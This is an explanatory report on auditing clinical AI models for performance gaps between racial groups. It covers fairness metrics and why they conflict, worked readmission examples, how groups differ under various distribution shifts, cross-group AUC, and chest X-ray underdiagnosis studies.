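# Fairness audits of clinical AI: measuring performance gaps between racial groups, and how the groups are defined

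## What a racial fairness audit of clinical AI measures

A fairness audit of a clinical AI system is a planned comparison of how well the system performs, or what care it assigns, across groups of patients. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, the groups are usually racial (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White). Researchers and hospitals run these audits because an overall average can hide differences between groups. A model that finds 72% of the sick patients in a hospital may find 75% of them in one group and 60% in another, which becomes clear only when each group is counted separately. A performance gap is the difference between two groups in a stated measure.

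Auditors examine three kinds of system: risk scores, image models and language models. Risk scores, the oldest kind, estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Software computes them from entries in the medical record, such as age, laboratory results and past diagnoses, and staff use them to decide which patients to assess further. Image models take an X-ray, a photograph of the skin or a scan of the retina and return the probability of a disease. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) surveyed audits of image models and found them concentrated in radiology, dermatology, ophthalmology and cardiology. The paper suggests this is partly because so few image collections include demographic data about patients. Language models read and write text, for example to summarise a chart, suggest diagnoses or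 answer a patient's question. They often produce no score, so an auditor either marks their answers against a key or gives them the same case twice, changing only the patient's stated race. The measures below apply directly to risk scores and image models, but apply to language models only where the answer can be reduced to yes or no.

### From a clinical decision to a threshold

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that comparing groups is simple in concept, but that the auditor makes a series of choices before computing anything, and some of those choices shape the result.

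An audit needs to start with the clinical decision that the AI tool changes, because that decision determines which errors matter. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, puts this decision first in its list of questions about any AI tool. If a readmission score misses a patient, that patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm wastes a nurse's afternoon. A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, but staff who get too many false alarms learn to ignore the true ones. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, therefore suggest comparing the share of missed cases between racial groups for readmission, and the share of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms for sepsis.

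An audit also depends on the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and that the auditor tests it against. Labels can be poor. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a manual check of ambulance records from a German emergency department found about 30% of the urgency categories to be wrong. Errors that fall mostly on one group are worse than random ones. For example, a care-management algorithm used cost as its label and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 ways of quantifying fairness and treats whether to trust the label as the first decision. An auditor who trusts it can compare performance, while one who doesn't can compare something that needs no label, such as the share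 of each group that the model flags. But comparing flags alone can make a flawless model look unfair if one group is sicker than the other. Ricci Lara and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 20 patients, eight of them sick in one group and four in the other, where a flawless model flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second.

The auditor then needs a race for every patient, usually the one in the medical record, and enough outcomes in each group to analyze. The number of outcomes often determines which groups the audit includes. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* compares algorithms for predicting which children would enter out-of-home placement. Asian children, Native American children, and children of other or unknown race had fewer than 20 placements combined, so the audit covered only Black and White children.

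The last element is the threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged for action. A gap between racial groups at one threshold may shrink or disappear at another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Many auditors take a shortcut instead. One is to pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which gives equal weight to detecting disease and avoiding false alarms, a balance that is almost never appropriate in medicine. In a chest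 X-ray audit described in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, the threshold was set so that the model wrongly flagged 20% of disease-free patients overall.

### The measures, in 1,000 imagined patients

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients for the risk of readmission within 30 days and plans to have a nurse visit everyone with a risk of 20% or above. The visits haven't started, so they can't have changed the outcomes.

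| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted, flagged | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Readmitted, not flagged | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Not readmitted, flagged | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Not readmitted, not flagged | 544 | 136 | 680 |
| Average predicted risk | 15% | 12% | 14.4% |

Prevalence, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 15% in both groups (120 of 800 and 30 of 200). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 75% in group A (90 of 120) and 60% in group B (18 of 30). The patients the model misses are the false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of patients *without* the outcome whom the model flags, here 20% in each group. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, in this case a return to hospital. It is 40% in group A and 35% in group B. Van Calster and colleagues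 consider positive predictive value more useful at the bedside, because a nurse knows which patients are flagged but doesn't yet know which will return.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isn't in the table because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery for every woman. An AUC computed inside group B compares that group's patients only with each other. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*,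 distinguish this from how well a model ranks a group's members against the whole population. If nurses work down a single list, the ranking against the whole population determines who gets a visit.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. Group A's average prediction of 15% matches its actual readmission rate. In group B the model predicted 24 readmissions and 30 occurred, so it underestimated that group's risk. Averages can match by luck, so a fuller check groups patients by predicted risk (near 10%, near 20%, and so on) and compares the prediction for each band with the share of patients who had the outcome. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly, which is a common fault. It is calculated by fitting a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's predictions, expressed as log-odds.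 A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread. If the slope is below 1, they are too extreme, which means too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. If it is above 1, they are not extreme enough.

None of these measures weighs one kind of error against the other. Net benefit does:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

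where *t* is the threshold. At 20% the weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter: the hospital will accept four wasted visits for each useful one. Group A's net benefit is (90 − 34) ÷ 800 = 0.070 and group B's is (18 − 8.5) ÷ 200 = 0.048. Visiting nobody scores zero, and visiting everybody scores about −0.06 in either group, so the score helps both groups and helps group A more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, proposed comparing groups in this way, and it was the only one of the 63 metrics in the review by Matos and colleagues that explicitly captured clinical utility. It needs care where prevalence differs, since a group with less disease has less to gain from any model.

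### Chance, and what is left after it

The 15-point gap in sensitivity is uncertain because group B's figure rests on only 30 patients with the outcome. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 42% to 75% for group B's sensitivity. For the gap, it runs from a slight advantage for group B to a 34-point advantage for group A. Roy and colleagues stress that precision is limited by the number of patients with the outcome, not the size of the group. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval for the gap would narrow to about 9 to 21 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for it. Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics are rarely reported with such intervals.

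A large performance gap between racial groups can be weaker evidence of a real difference than a small one. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts death in a US intensive care unit and found an AUC of 0.97 for Hispanic patients, 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. They then used a bootstrap test, which redraws the patients at random many times and recomputes the result. The small gap between White and Black patients was statistically significant, but the much larger one between Hispanic and White patients was not, and Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data. On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the model scored far lower for Black patients than for White patients (0.45 against 0.62). But this measure tends to be lower when fewer patients die, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients, so the difference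 in death rates may explain some of the gap.

Even a statistically reliable performance gap doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model can predict as accurately as the data allow for every group and still perform unequally, because illness and its causes are distributed differently across the groups. They also show that some fairness measures can't be satisfied together, and argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness too. In a study of simulated patients, Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations for an audit that finds no gap: there is none, the audit tested in the wrong place, or the group was too small for the test to detect one.

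*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports a typical fairness audit. It tests a readmission model on 62,285 records and tolerates gaps between groups of up to 0.05 in AUC and 10 percentage points in the share of missed cases. The gaps between racial groups were well within both limits, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.69. Yet at a threshold taken from the Youden index, the model missed at least 37% of readmissions in every group. Matos and colleagues prefer requiring a minimum acceptable performance for all groups to pursuing parity regardless of the consequences. This audit supports their view well, because the model performed almost equally across groups but served all of them badly if the missed patients needed help. The share of missed cases was highest, at 40.5%, in the category "Other/Unknown", which hardly defines a racial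 group.

### Race as a social category

Self-reported race is the category a person chooses from a preset list. Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, note that these lists differ between countries and change over time. The categories overlap only loosely with ancestry, meaning where a person's genetic variants come from. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, compared self-reported race and ethnicity with ancestry in 230,016 genomes from a large US health study. They found gradients rather than discrete clusters, and 93.4% of the genetic variance lay within the racial and ethnic groups. Black participants had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but 483 of them had at least half European ancestry. Hispanic participants averaged 50%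 European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, and all three figures varied widely between individuals. Even ancestry from the same continent is a poor guide to physical traits, since West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index.

Race is still relevant to health. People whom others treat as Black or Asian may live in different places, breathe different air, earn different incomes and get different care when they fall ill, so race can correlate with all of these even though it has no biological basis. Were and colleagues cite a National Academies report that calls race a powerful predictor of unequal treatment and outcomes. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in hospital whose predictions for Black patients improved once its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education. Race had been a poor proxy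 for some of those factors. Auditors need to look at race to see such differences, but they can't learn what lies behind them from race alone.

Every racial audit of a clinical model therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a gap reflects a faulty model, a faulty label, a real difference in how illness is distributed, or chance. The second is whether the audit compared the right groups. A figure for "Asian" patients, for example, averages results for people of mostly East Asian and mostly South Asian ancestry, and a model could perform poorly for one group without changing the average much.

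## Theory: why an accurate model can perform unequally

An accurate model can still show a performance gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients. In group A, 800 patients have a 10% risk of the outcome and 200 have a 40% risk. In group B, 500 have a 10% risk and 500 have a 40% risk. The model estimates every patient's risk correctly, and the hospital flags those at 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
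|---|---|---|
| Outcome, flagged | 80 | 200 |
| Outcome, not flagged | 80 | 50 |
| No outcome, flagged | 120 | 300 |
| No outcome, not flagged | 720 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 40% |

No patient's score is wrong, but the hospital misses half of the outcomes in group A and a fifth of those in group B. It misses a larger share in group A because 800 of that group's patients are low-risk, and a tenth of them, 80 people, still have the outcome. An auditor who compared sensitivity would conclude that the model fails group A. One who compared false positive rates would worry about needless interventions in group B, and one who compared positive predictive values would find no difference between the groups.

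### Four criteria and how they conflict

Each of those auditors applies a different definition of fairness. In the table below, Y is the outcome, R the score, F whether the hospital flags the patient, and G the group. The sign ⟂ means "is independent of".

| Criterion | In words | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in every group | F ⟂ G, given Y | Fails (50% and 80%; 14% and 40%) |
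| Predictive parity | Flagged patients have the same chance of the outcome in every group | Y ⟂ G, given F = 1 | Holds (40%) |
| Sufficiency | Patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group | Y ⟂ G, given R | Holds |
| Demographic parity | Scores have the same distribution in every group | R ⟂ G | Fails (the hospital flags 20% and 50%) |

Equalized odds applies at a single threshold. Separation (R ⟂ G, given Y) is the stricter version for scores, and a model that meets it has equalized odds at every threshold. Roy and colleagues reduce equalized odds to one number, the larger of the two gaps, which is 30 percentage points here. Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration. If patients scored at 10% had a 20% risk in both groups, the scores would be wrong, but sufficiency would hold because the same score would correspond to the same risk in both groups.

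The example meets two criteria and fails two, and no adjustment could make it meet all four. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about predicting reoffending, gives the reason for flags. By definition, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is positive predictive value. Dividing by the number of patients without the outcome gives

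false positive rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are trivial models that produce no false positives or detect no cases. In the example, prevalence is 16% in group A and 25% in group B, so predictive parity and equalized odds can't both hold.

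Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2016). They asked for three things: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's prevalence, *s* the average score of its patients with the outcome and *h* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its prevalence, so *ps* + (1 − *p*)*h* = *p*, which rearranges to

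*h* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *s* and *h* are the same in both groups, the left side of the equation is also the same, so *p* must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *s* is 1 and *h* is 0. In the example, the average score among patients with the outcome is 25% in group A and 34% in group B. Among patients without the outcome, it is 14% in group A and 22% in group B.

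Demographic parity has the same problem. If every score is equally common in both groups and corresponds to the same risk in both, the groups must have the same prevalence.

Equal prevalence removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make the error rates equal. If all 1,000 patients in a third group had a 16% risk, its prevalence would match group A's, but the hospital would flag none of them, so its sensitivity would be zero.

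A hospital could still require equalized odds and give up predictive parity. The best rule of that kind in the example flags all 200 of group A's high-risk patients, plus about 141 of its low-risk patients picked at random, but only 368 of group B's 500 high-risk patients. Sensitivity is then 59% and the false positive rate 29% in both groups. But 132 people in group B with a 40% risk go without help, while 141 people in group A with a 10% risk get it, solely because of their group.

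In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) conclude from the incompatibility between criteria that the choice of criterion depends on the clinical use and the disparity at issue. They choose calibration for their own work. Their conclusion seems right, but it doesn't explain how an auditor should interpret a gap in any of the other measures.

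### How groups can differ

The analysis by Pfohl and colleagues is the fullest attempt to explain why an accurate model can perform unequally. It starts with the best model the data allow, which returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. This model has in effect unlimited data, so poor training can't explain any remaining gap. The race-free version uses only clinical inputs, and the race-aware version also uses race. (The analysis covers any kind of group, but this report is concerned with race.) The paper then describes four basic ways groups can differ. Race itself doesn't cause illness in any of them. Instead, an unmeasured factor that is more common in one group affects the inputs or the outcome.

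Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs differs between groups, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk in either group. For example, one group might include more smokers, with smoking equally dangerous in both. Groups A and B above are another example. Once the inputs are known, a patient's race adds nothing to the prediction, so the best race-free model meets sufficiency, although its error rates generally differ between the groups.

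In *outcome shift*, the reverse case, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups but carry different risks. Two groups might have identical blood pressures while one has worse access to follow-up care, which the medical record doesn't capture. A model that doesn't use race can only predict the average of the two risks, so it underestimates one group's risk and overestimates the other's. Adding race as an input corrects these estimates, though error rates still differ.

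Both descriptions suit risk scores, where the inputs come before the outcome. In diagnosis, the disease usually comes first and produces the inputs, as a tumour produces a shadow on an X-ray. *Label shift* then means that the disease is more common in one group, but patients with the disease look the same in both groups, and so do people without it. Separation is guaranteed only in this setting, where it holds for any race-free model, accurate or not. Sufficiency, however, fails. If a shadow appears in 80% of patients with a tumour and 10% of patients without one, then 47% of patients with a shadow have a tumour in a group with 10% prevalence, compared with 77% in a group with 30% prevalence. A race-aware model would give the two groups different scores for the same shadow, which restores sufficiency but makes the error rates unequal.

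Under *presentation shift*, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different in each, as a red rash does on light and dark skin. A model that doesn't use race is not guaranteed to meet either criterion here, and one that does is guaranteed to meet only sufficiency.

| How the groups differ | Best race-free model | Best race-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
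| Outcome shift | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Sufficiency |

Real data probably mix these patterns. Pfohl and colleagues consider two mixtures, covariate with outcome shift and label with presentation shift, and both give the same results as outcome shift alone. So the best race-aware model meets sufficiency in every setting but is never guaranteed to have equal error rates. Neither version of the best model ensures equal average performance across groups in any setting.

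When the other inputs reveal a patient's group almost perfectly, leaving race out makes little difference, because the best model without it can still distinguish the groups. This matters most for images, since some models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. Adding group membership generally improved the predictions, except under covariate shift and where the inputs already separated the groups. Sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag) didn't always improve with the predictions, and often one rose while the other fell, but net benefit did improve. An auditor who tracks sensitivity alone could therefore mistake a better model for a worse one.

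They also predicted income and enrolment in public health insurance from California census records, for which nobody knows the true causes of the differences. Adding race as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every racial group, and differences in the other inputs didn't generally explain the gaps. For income, adding race helped less, and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps. Two outcomes in the same state's population can therefore call for different explanations, although these aren't clinical predictions.

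### Comparing like with like

If a difference in some variable explains a gap, the gap should disappear once the auditor holds that variable fixed. Pfohl and colleagues do this by weighting. The auditor chooses a variable and estimates, for each patient in the whole population, the probability that someone with that patient's value of the variable belongs to group A. Weighting patients by these probabilities makes the variable's distribution in the whole population match its distribution in group A. The auditor then compares the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in group A. If the two are equal, the variable accounts for the gap between the model's performance in group A and its overall performance.

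In the example, the whole population has 1,300 low-risk and 700 high-risk patients, and overall sensitivity is 68%. Reweighting the population to group A's mix of 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk patients gives a sensitivity of 50%, the same as group A's. Reweighting it to group B's mix gives 80%, the same as group B's, so the difference in risk mix explains the whole gap.

Now suppose that the 500 patients in group B whom the model scores at 10% really have a 20% risk, because of something the model doesn't measure. Group B then has 300 outcomes, of which the hospital catches 200, so its sensitivity falls to 67%. The gap with group A shrinks from 30 points to 17, although the model has become worse for group B and no worse for group A. The weighted comparison detects the problem. If the whole population had group B's mix of scores, its sensitivity would be 74%, almost 8 points higher than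 group B's.

The choice of variable determines what the comparison tests. Holding the inputs of a race-free model fixed tests whether the same inputs carry the same risk in every group. Holding the score fixed tests sufficiency. Holding the outcome fixed removes the gap only under label shift, and only for a race-free model. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the variable based on medical knowledge about what causes what, and using the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. Some auditors of X-ray models similarly resample their test sets so that the groups match.

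The method's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it can't reliably distinguish a bad model from a difference in the data. If the hospital in the original example had mistakenly flagged the patients with a 10% risk instead of those with a 40% risk, sensitivity would be 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Holding the risk factor fixed would again explain the gap completely, because the hospital makes the same mistake for patients with the same risk in both groups. More realistically, a model might fit one kind of patient poorly because the training data contained few of them. If one group has more such patients, the weighted comparison will explain the gap by the mix of patients, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is not at fault.

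Holding the score fixed can also miss a poor fit. A model that gave everyone in group A a score of 16% and everyone in group B a score of 25% would be calibrated and would meet sufficiency. But at a threshold of 20%, it would flag all of group B and none of group A, not even the 200 patients in group A with a 40% risk. Any audit that relies on weighting therefore needs separate evidence that the model fits each group well. The paper leaves to future work how to separate errors due to limited data from the gaps that even the best model would show, a problem that will be worst in small groups.

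In the census data, the race-free income model violated sufficiency for the category "Other". Adding race as an input didn't fix this, but fitting a separate model to that group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the cause. In theory the race-aware model should have satisfied sufficiency, and with enough data it presumably would have.

### When patients are missing from the data

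Everything so far assumes that the data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, but often they don't. People without insurance may never enter the records, and people who fall ill may go to another hospital or die at home. Pfohl and colleagues treat this as selection, and its effect depends on what determines the selection.

If a patient's inclusion in the training data depends only on the model's inputs or only on the patient's group, the best race-aware model still predicts correctly for everyone, including the people left out of the data. For example, having few young patients in the data doesn't change the risk of a young patient with given test results.

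Selection that depends on the outcome does more damage. One of the paper's simulations keeps 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. Of every 100 patients with a true risk of 40%, the data would contain 32 with the outcome and 24 without, so a model trained on them would estimate the risk at 57%. The error is the same in both groups, so the model meets sufficiency but isn't calibrated.

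The worst case is selection that depends on both outcome and group. Another simulation keeps 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. Among patients with a true risk of 40%, the risk in the selected data is 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A race-aware model will learn these incorrect risks. No calibration check on these data will reveal the error, and neither will the weighted comparison that holds the score fixed. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital would help these patients in the first group and send home those in the second, even though their true risk is the same.

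No test on the selected data can reveal this, because the evidence is missing from that data. Collecting more records in the same way wouldn't help. The auditor has to assume something about how patients came to be in the data, or get outside information, for example by following up a sample of people who left. Biased labels create much the same problem when the patient is present but the recorded outcome is wrong.

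### Ranking patients across groups

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap between group AUCs as its main fairness measure because AUC needs no threshold and so seems to avoid several of these difficulties. But an AUC computed within each group, as Roy and colleagues compute it, does not measure how patients in one group rank against patients in other groups on a shared list.

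The cross-group AUC measures this as the chance that a random patient from one group who has the outcome scores higher than a random patient from another group who does not, with ties counting as half. The figures below are for the example, where every prediction is right.

| | Against patients without the outcome in A | Against patients without the outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome in A | 0.68 | 0.55 |
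| Patients with the outcome in B | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The within-group AUCs, 0.68 and 0.70, are almost equal, but they don't show a large difference in how patients rank across groups. Group A's patients with the outcome outrank group B's patients without it only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while group B's patients with the outcome outrank group A's patients without it 83% of the time. This difference isn't evidence of a fault, because the scores here are perfect, so cross-group AUC needs the same care in interpretation as sensitivity.

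The table gets unwieldy with many groups, since five groups need 25 values. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a single value per group, the group-level AUC, which uses every pair containing at least one member of the group. They also propose a group-level version of the concordance index, a measure related to AUC that gives the chance that the patient who has the event sooner also has the higher score. They applied both measures to PREVENT, a US equation for the ten-year risk of heart attacks and strokes caused by narrowed arteries, using records of 166,088 test patients, 2,934 of whom had such an event.

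| | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance index within group | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Group-level concordance index | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| AUC within group | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| Group-level AUC | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |

Within groups, PREVENT seems to rank Black, White and Asian patients about equally well. At the group level, Asian patients' figures are much better than the others' on the concordance index but much worse on AUC. The two measures also disagree for Hispanic patients, whose group-level concordance index is 0.841, against 0.775 for non-Hispanic patients, while their AUC is 0.710, against 0.785. For people with public insurance, the concordance index falls from 0.683 to 0.630 when the comparison includes other groups, while AUC rises from 0.676 to 0.825. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns related but not identical, which understates the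 disagreement. The results are good evidence that within-group figures leave something out, but they don't reliably identify which patients PREVENT ranks badly.

A single figure per group can also hide errors. In the example, group-level AUC is 0.713 for group A and 0.717 for group B, because both groups share the same cross-group pairs, whose AUCs of 0.55 and 0.83 partly cancel out. If a model scored everyone in a group too low, the group's patients with the outcome would rank too low against patients from other groups, but its patients without the outcome would rank correctly more often, so averaging the two could hide the error. With only a few groups, the full table of cross-group figures seems better.

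Cross-group pairs also explain why the overall AUC in the example, 0.709, is higher than the AUC of either group. Overall sensitivity can't be higher than both groups' sensitivities, because it is always their average, weighted by how many patients in each group have the outcome. Statisticians call measures that average in this way collapsible. AUC isn't collapsible, because about half of all the pairs in the example involve one patient from each group, and no within-group AUC counts them. *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI*, by Matos and colleagues (August 2026), is about this property.

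The discrepancy can be much larger in the other direction, with the overall AUC below the AUC within each group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a score that ranks patients perfectly within each group but places everyone in one group above everyone in the other. With two groups of equal size and prevalence, the AUC is 1 in each group but 0.75 overall, because the score ranks all the within-group pairs correctly but half of the cross-group pairs incorrectly.

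This can mislead a hospital that is choosing between two models. One model may have the higher AUC in every racial group but the lower AUC overall, and which model has the higher overall AUC may depend on the hospital's mix of patients from each group. Movahhedrad and colleagues have no clinical data and don't claim that such reversals are common, but they found some when comparing 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one method beat another on all four tasks but lost on some mixture of the tasks. Giving each method's scores the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals. For a clinical model, the same fix would impose demographic parity, which discards real differences in risk between groups.

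### Net benefit or equal error rates

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, a 2025 preprint by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, reviews the fairness metrics that researchers have developed. It lists 62 metrics from 41 publications. The published version lists 63 from 42, according to *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary by the trade publication HealthManagement.org. In the preprint, 15 metrics need no label and 47 compare performance. Of those 47, 26 depend on a threshold, including 18 that compare partial measures of error, such as sensitivity. Another 11 compare discrimination, mostly through AUC or a similar measure, and five compare calibration. Only 18 of the 62 metrics came from work on healthcare. The review left out causal definitions of fairness.

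The argument for net benefit, the review's only measure of clinical utility, is that it measures how much patients gain from the decision. In the example, net benefit at a threshold of 20% is 0.050 in group A and 0.125 in group B. Under the rule that equalised both error rates, it falls to 0.032 and 0.092. Group A loses even though its low sensitivity prompted the change, because its extra visits go to patients whose risk is too low to justify them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, together with AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks by outcome.

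The gap in net benefit between group A (0.050) and group B (0.125) mostly reflects group B's larger number of high-risk patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) argues that a model should be judged by whether it improves on the default decisions of treating everyone or treating no one. By that measure, the two groups gain almost equally. In group A the better default is to visit nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, so the model adds 0.050. In group B the better default is to visit everybody, which already yields 0.0625, so the model adds another 0.0625.

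Critics can reply that net benefit is calculated from recorded outcomes, so a biased label distorts it, and that it applies one exchange rate between missed cases and needless interventions, although patients may disagree about that rate. Pfohl and colleagues also note that accurate prediction serves every group only if patients at higher risk gain more from treatment and the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. If a clinic has 300 places for 700 flagged patients, its net benefit at a 20% threshold doesn't determine which patients should get them. And if people in one group are sicker because of poor housing or past neglect, accurate prediction and efficient treatment can leave those causes unaddressed.

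The main argument for equal error rates is that people who are going to fall ill arguably have the same claim to be found whatever their race. Eighty people in group A will have the outcome without having received a visit, and the accuracy of their predicted risk doesn't help them. Requiring equal error rates also puts pressure on developers to fill gaps in their information. A predicted risk is correct only relative to the information available, and a hospital may have less information about some groups, for instance because their members see doctors less often or get fewer tests.

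Suppose that, in the same example, a blood test could divide group A's 800 low-risk patients into 100 with a 45% risk and 700 with a 5% risk. The hospital would then flag the 100 too. Group A's sensitivity would rise from 50% to 78%, almost level with group B's, and its net benefit from 0.050 to 0.081. The original model was calibrated and was the best possible one for its inputs, but a model that also used the blood test would be much better for group A. Net benefit alone did not show that such an improvement was possible, while the gap in sensitivity was a reason to look for one.

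However, a gap in sensitivity can also appear when there is nothing to find. If no blood test can divide the 800 patients, the only way to equalise the error rates is to treat people with the same risk differently, which leaves both groups worse off. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the quality of the model, so a rule that requires them to be equal can penalise a hospital for having patients with different risks. This is a strong objection to requiring equal error rates, but a much weaker one to using a gap as a prompt for investigation, provided that the auditor then checks calibration in each group and asks what information is missing and for whom, rather than simply moving the threshold until the error rates match.

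## Test-set audits of medical image models

The simplest way to audit an image model is to run it on stored images with known labels and split the results by patients' recorded race. Such an audit can't affect anyone's care, and other researchers can repeat it if the images are public. Most of the evidence comes from two large public collections of chest X-rays that include race data, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California. Software extracts the image labels, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or "no finding", from the radiologists' reports. Researchers usually divide the patients at random, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest.

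### The dispute over underdiagnosis

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether X-ray models overlook disease more often in some groups than in others. They trained one type of neural network separately on MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images), CheXpert (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health), and on all three together. The network received only the images. For each group, they calculated the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of images labelled with any disease that the model marked "no finding". This is formally a false positive rate, because the label being predicted is "no finding". Underdiagnosis matters most if a hospital uses the model for triage, because a sick patient marked as healthy has to wait longer for a doctor.

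Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had data on patients' race only for the MIMIC-CXR dataset. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for other racial groups. It was also higher for women, patients under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. People who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. The model was also less likely to wrongly mark healthy people in these groups as ill. The researchers took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was only noisier for a group would make more errors of both kinds.

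In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that differences between the groups' data could produce the same pattern. Some of these differences are in the patients themselves. In CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. They expected a single threshold to give unequal error rates across groups that differ so much in age and prevalence, even if each disease looks the same in every group.

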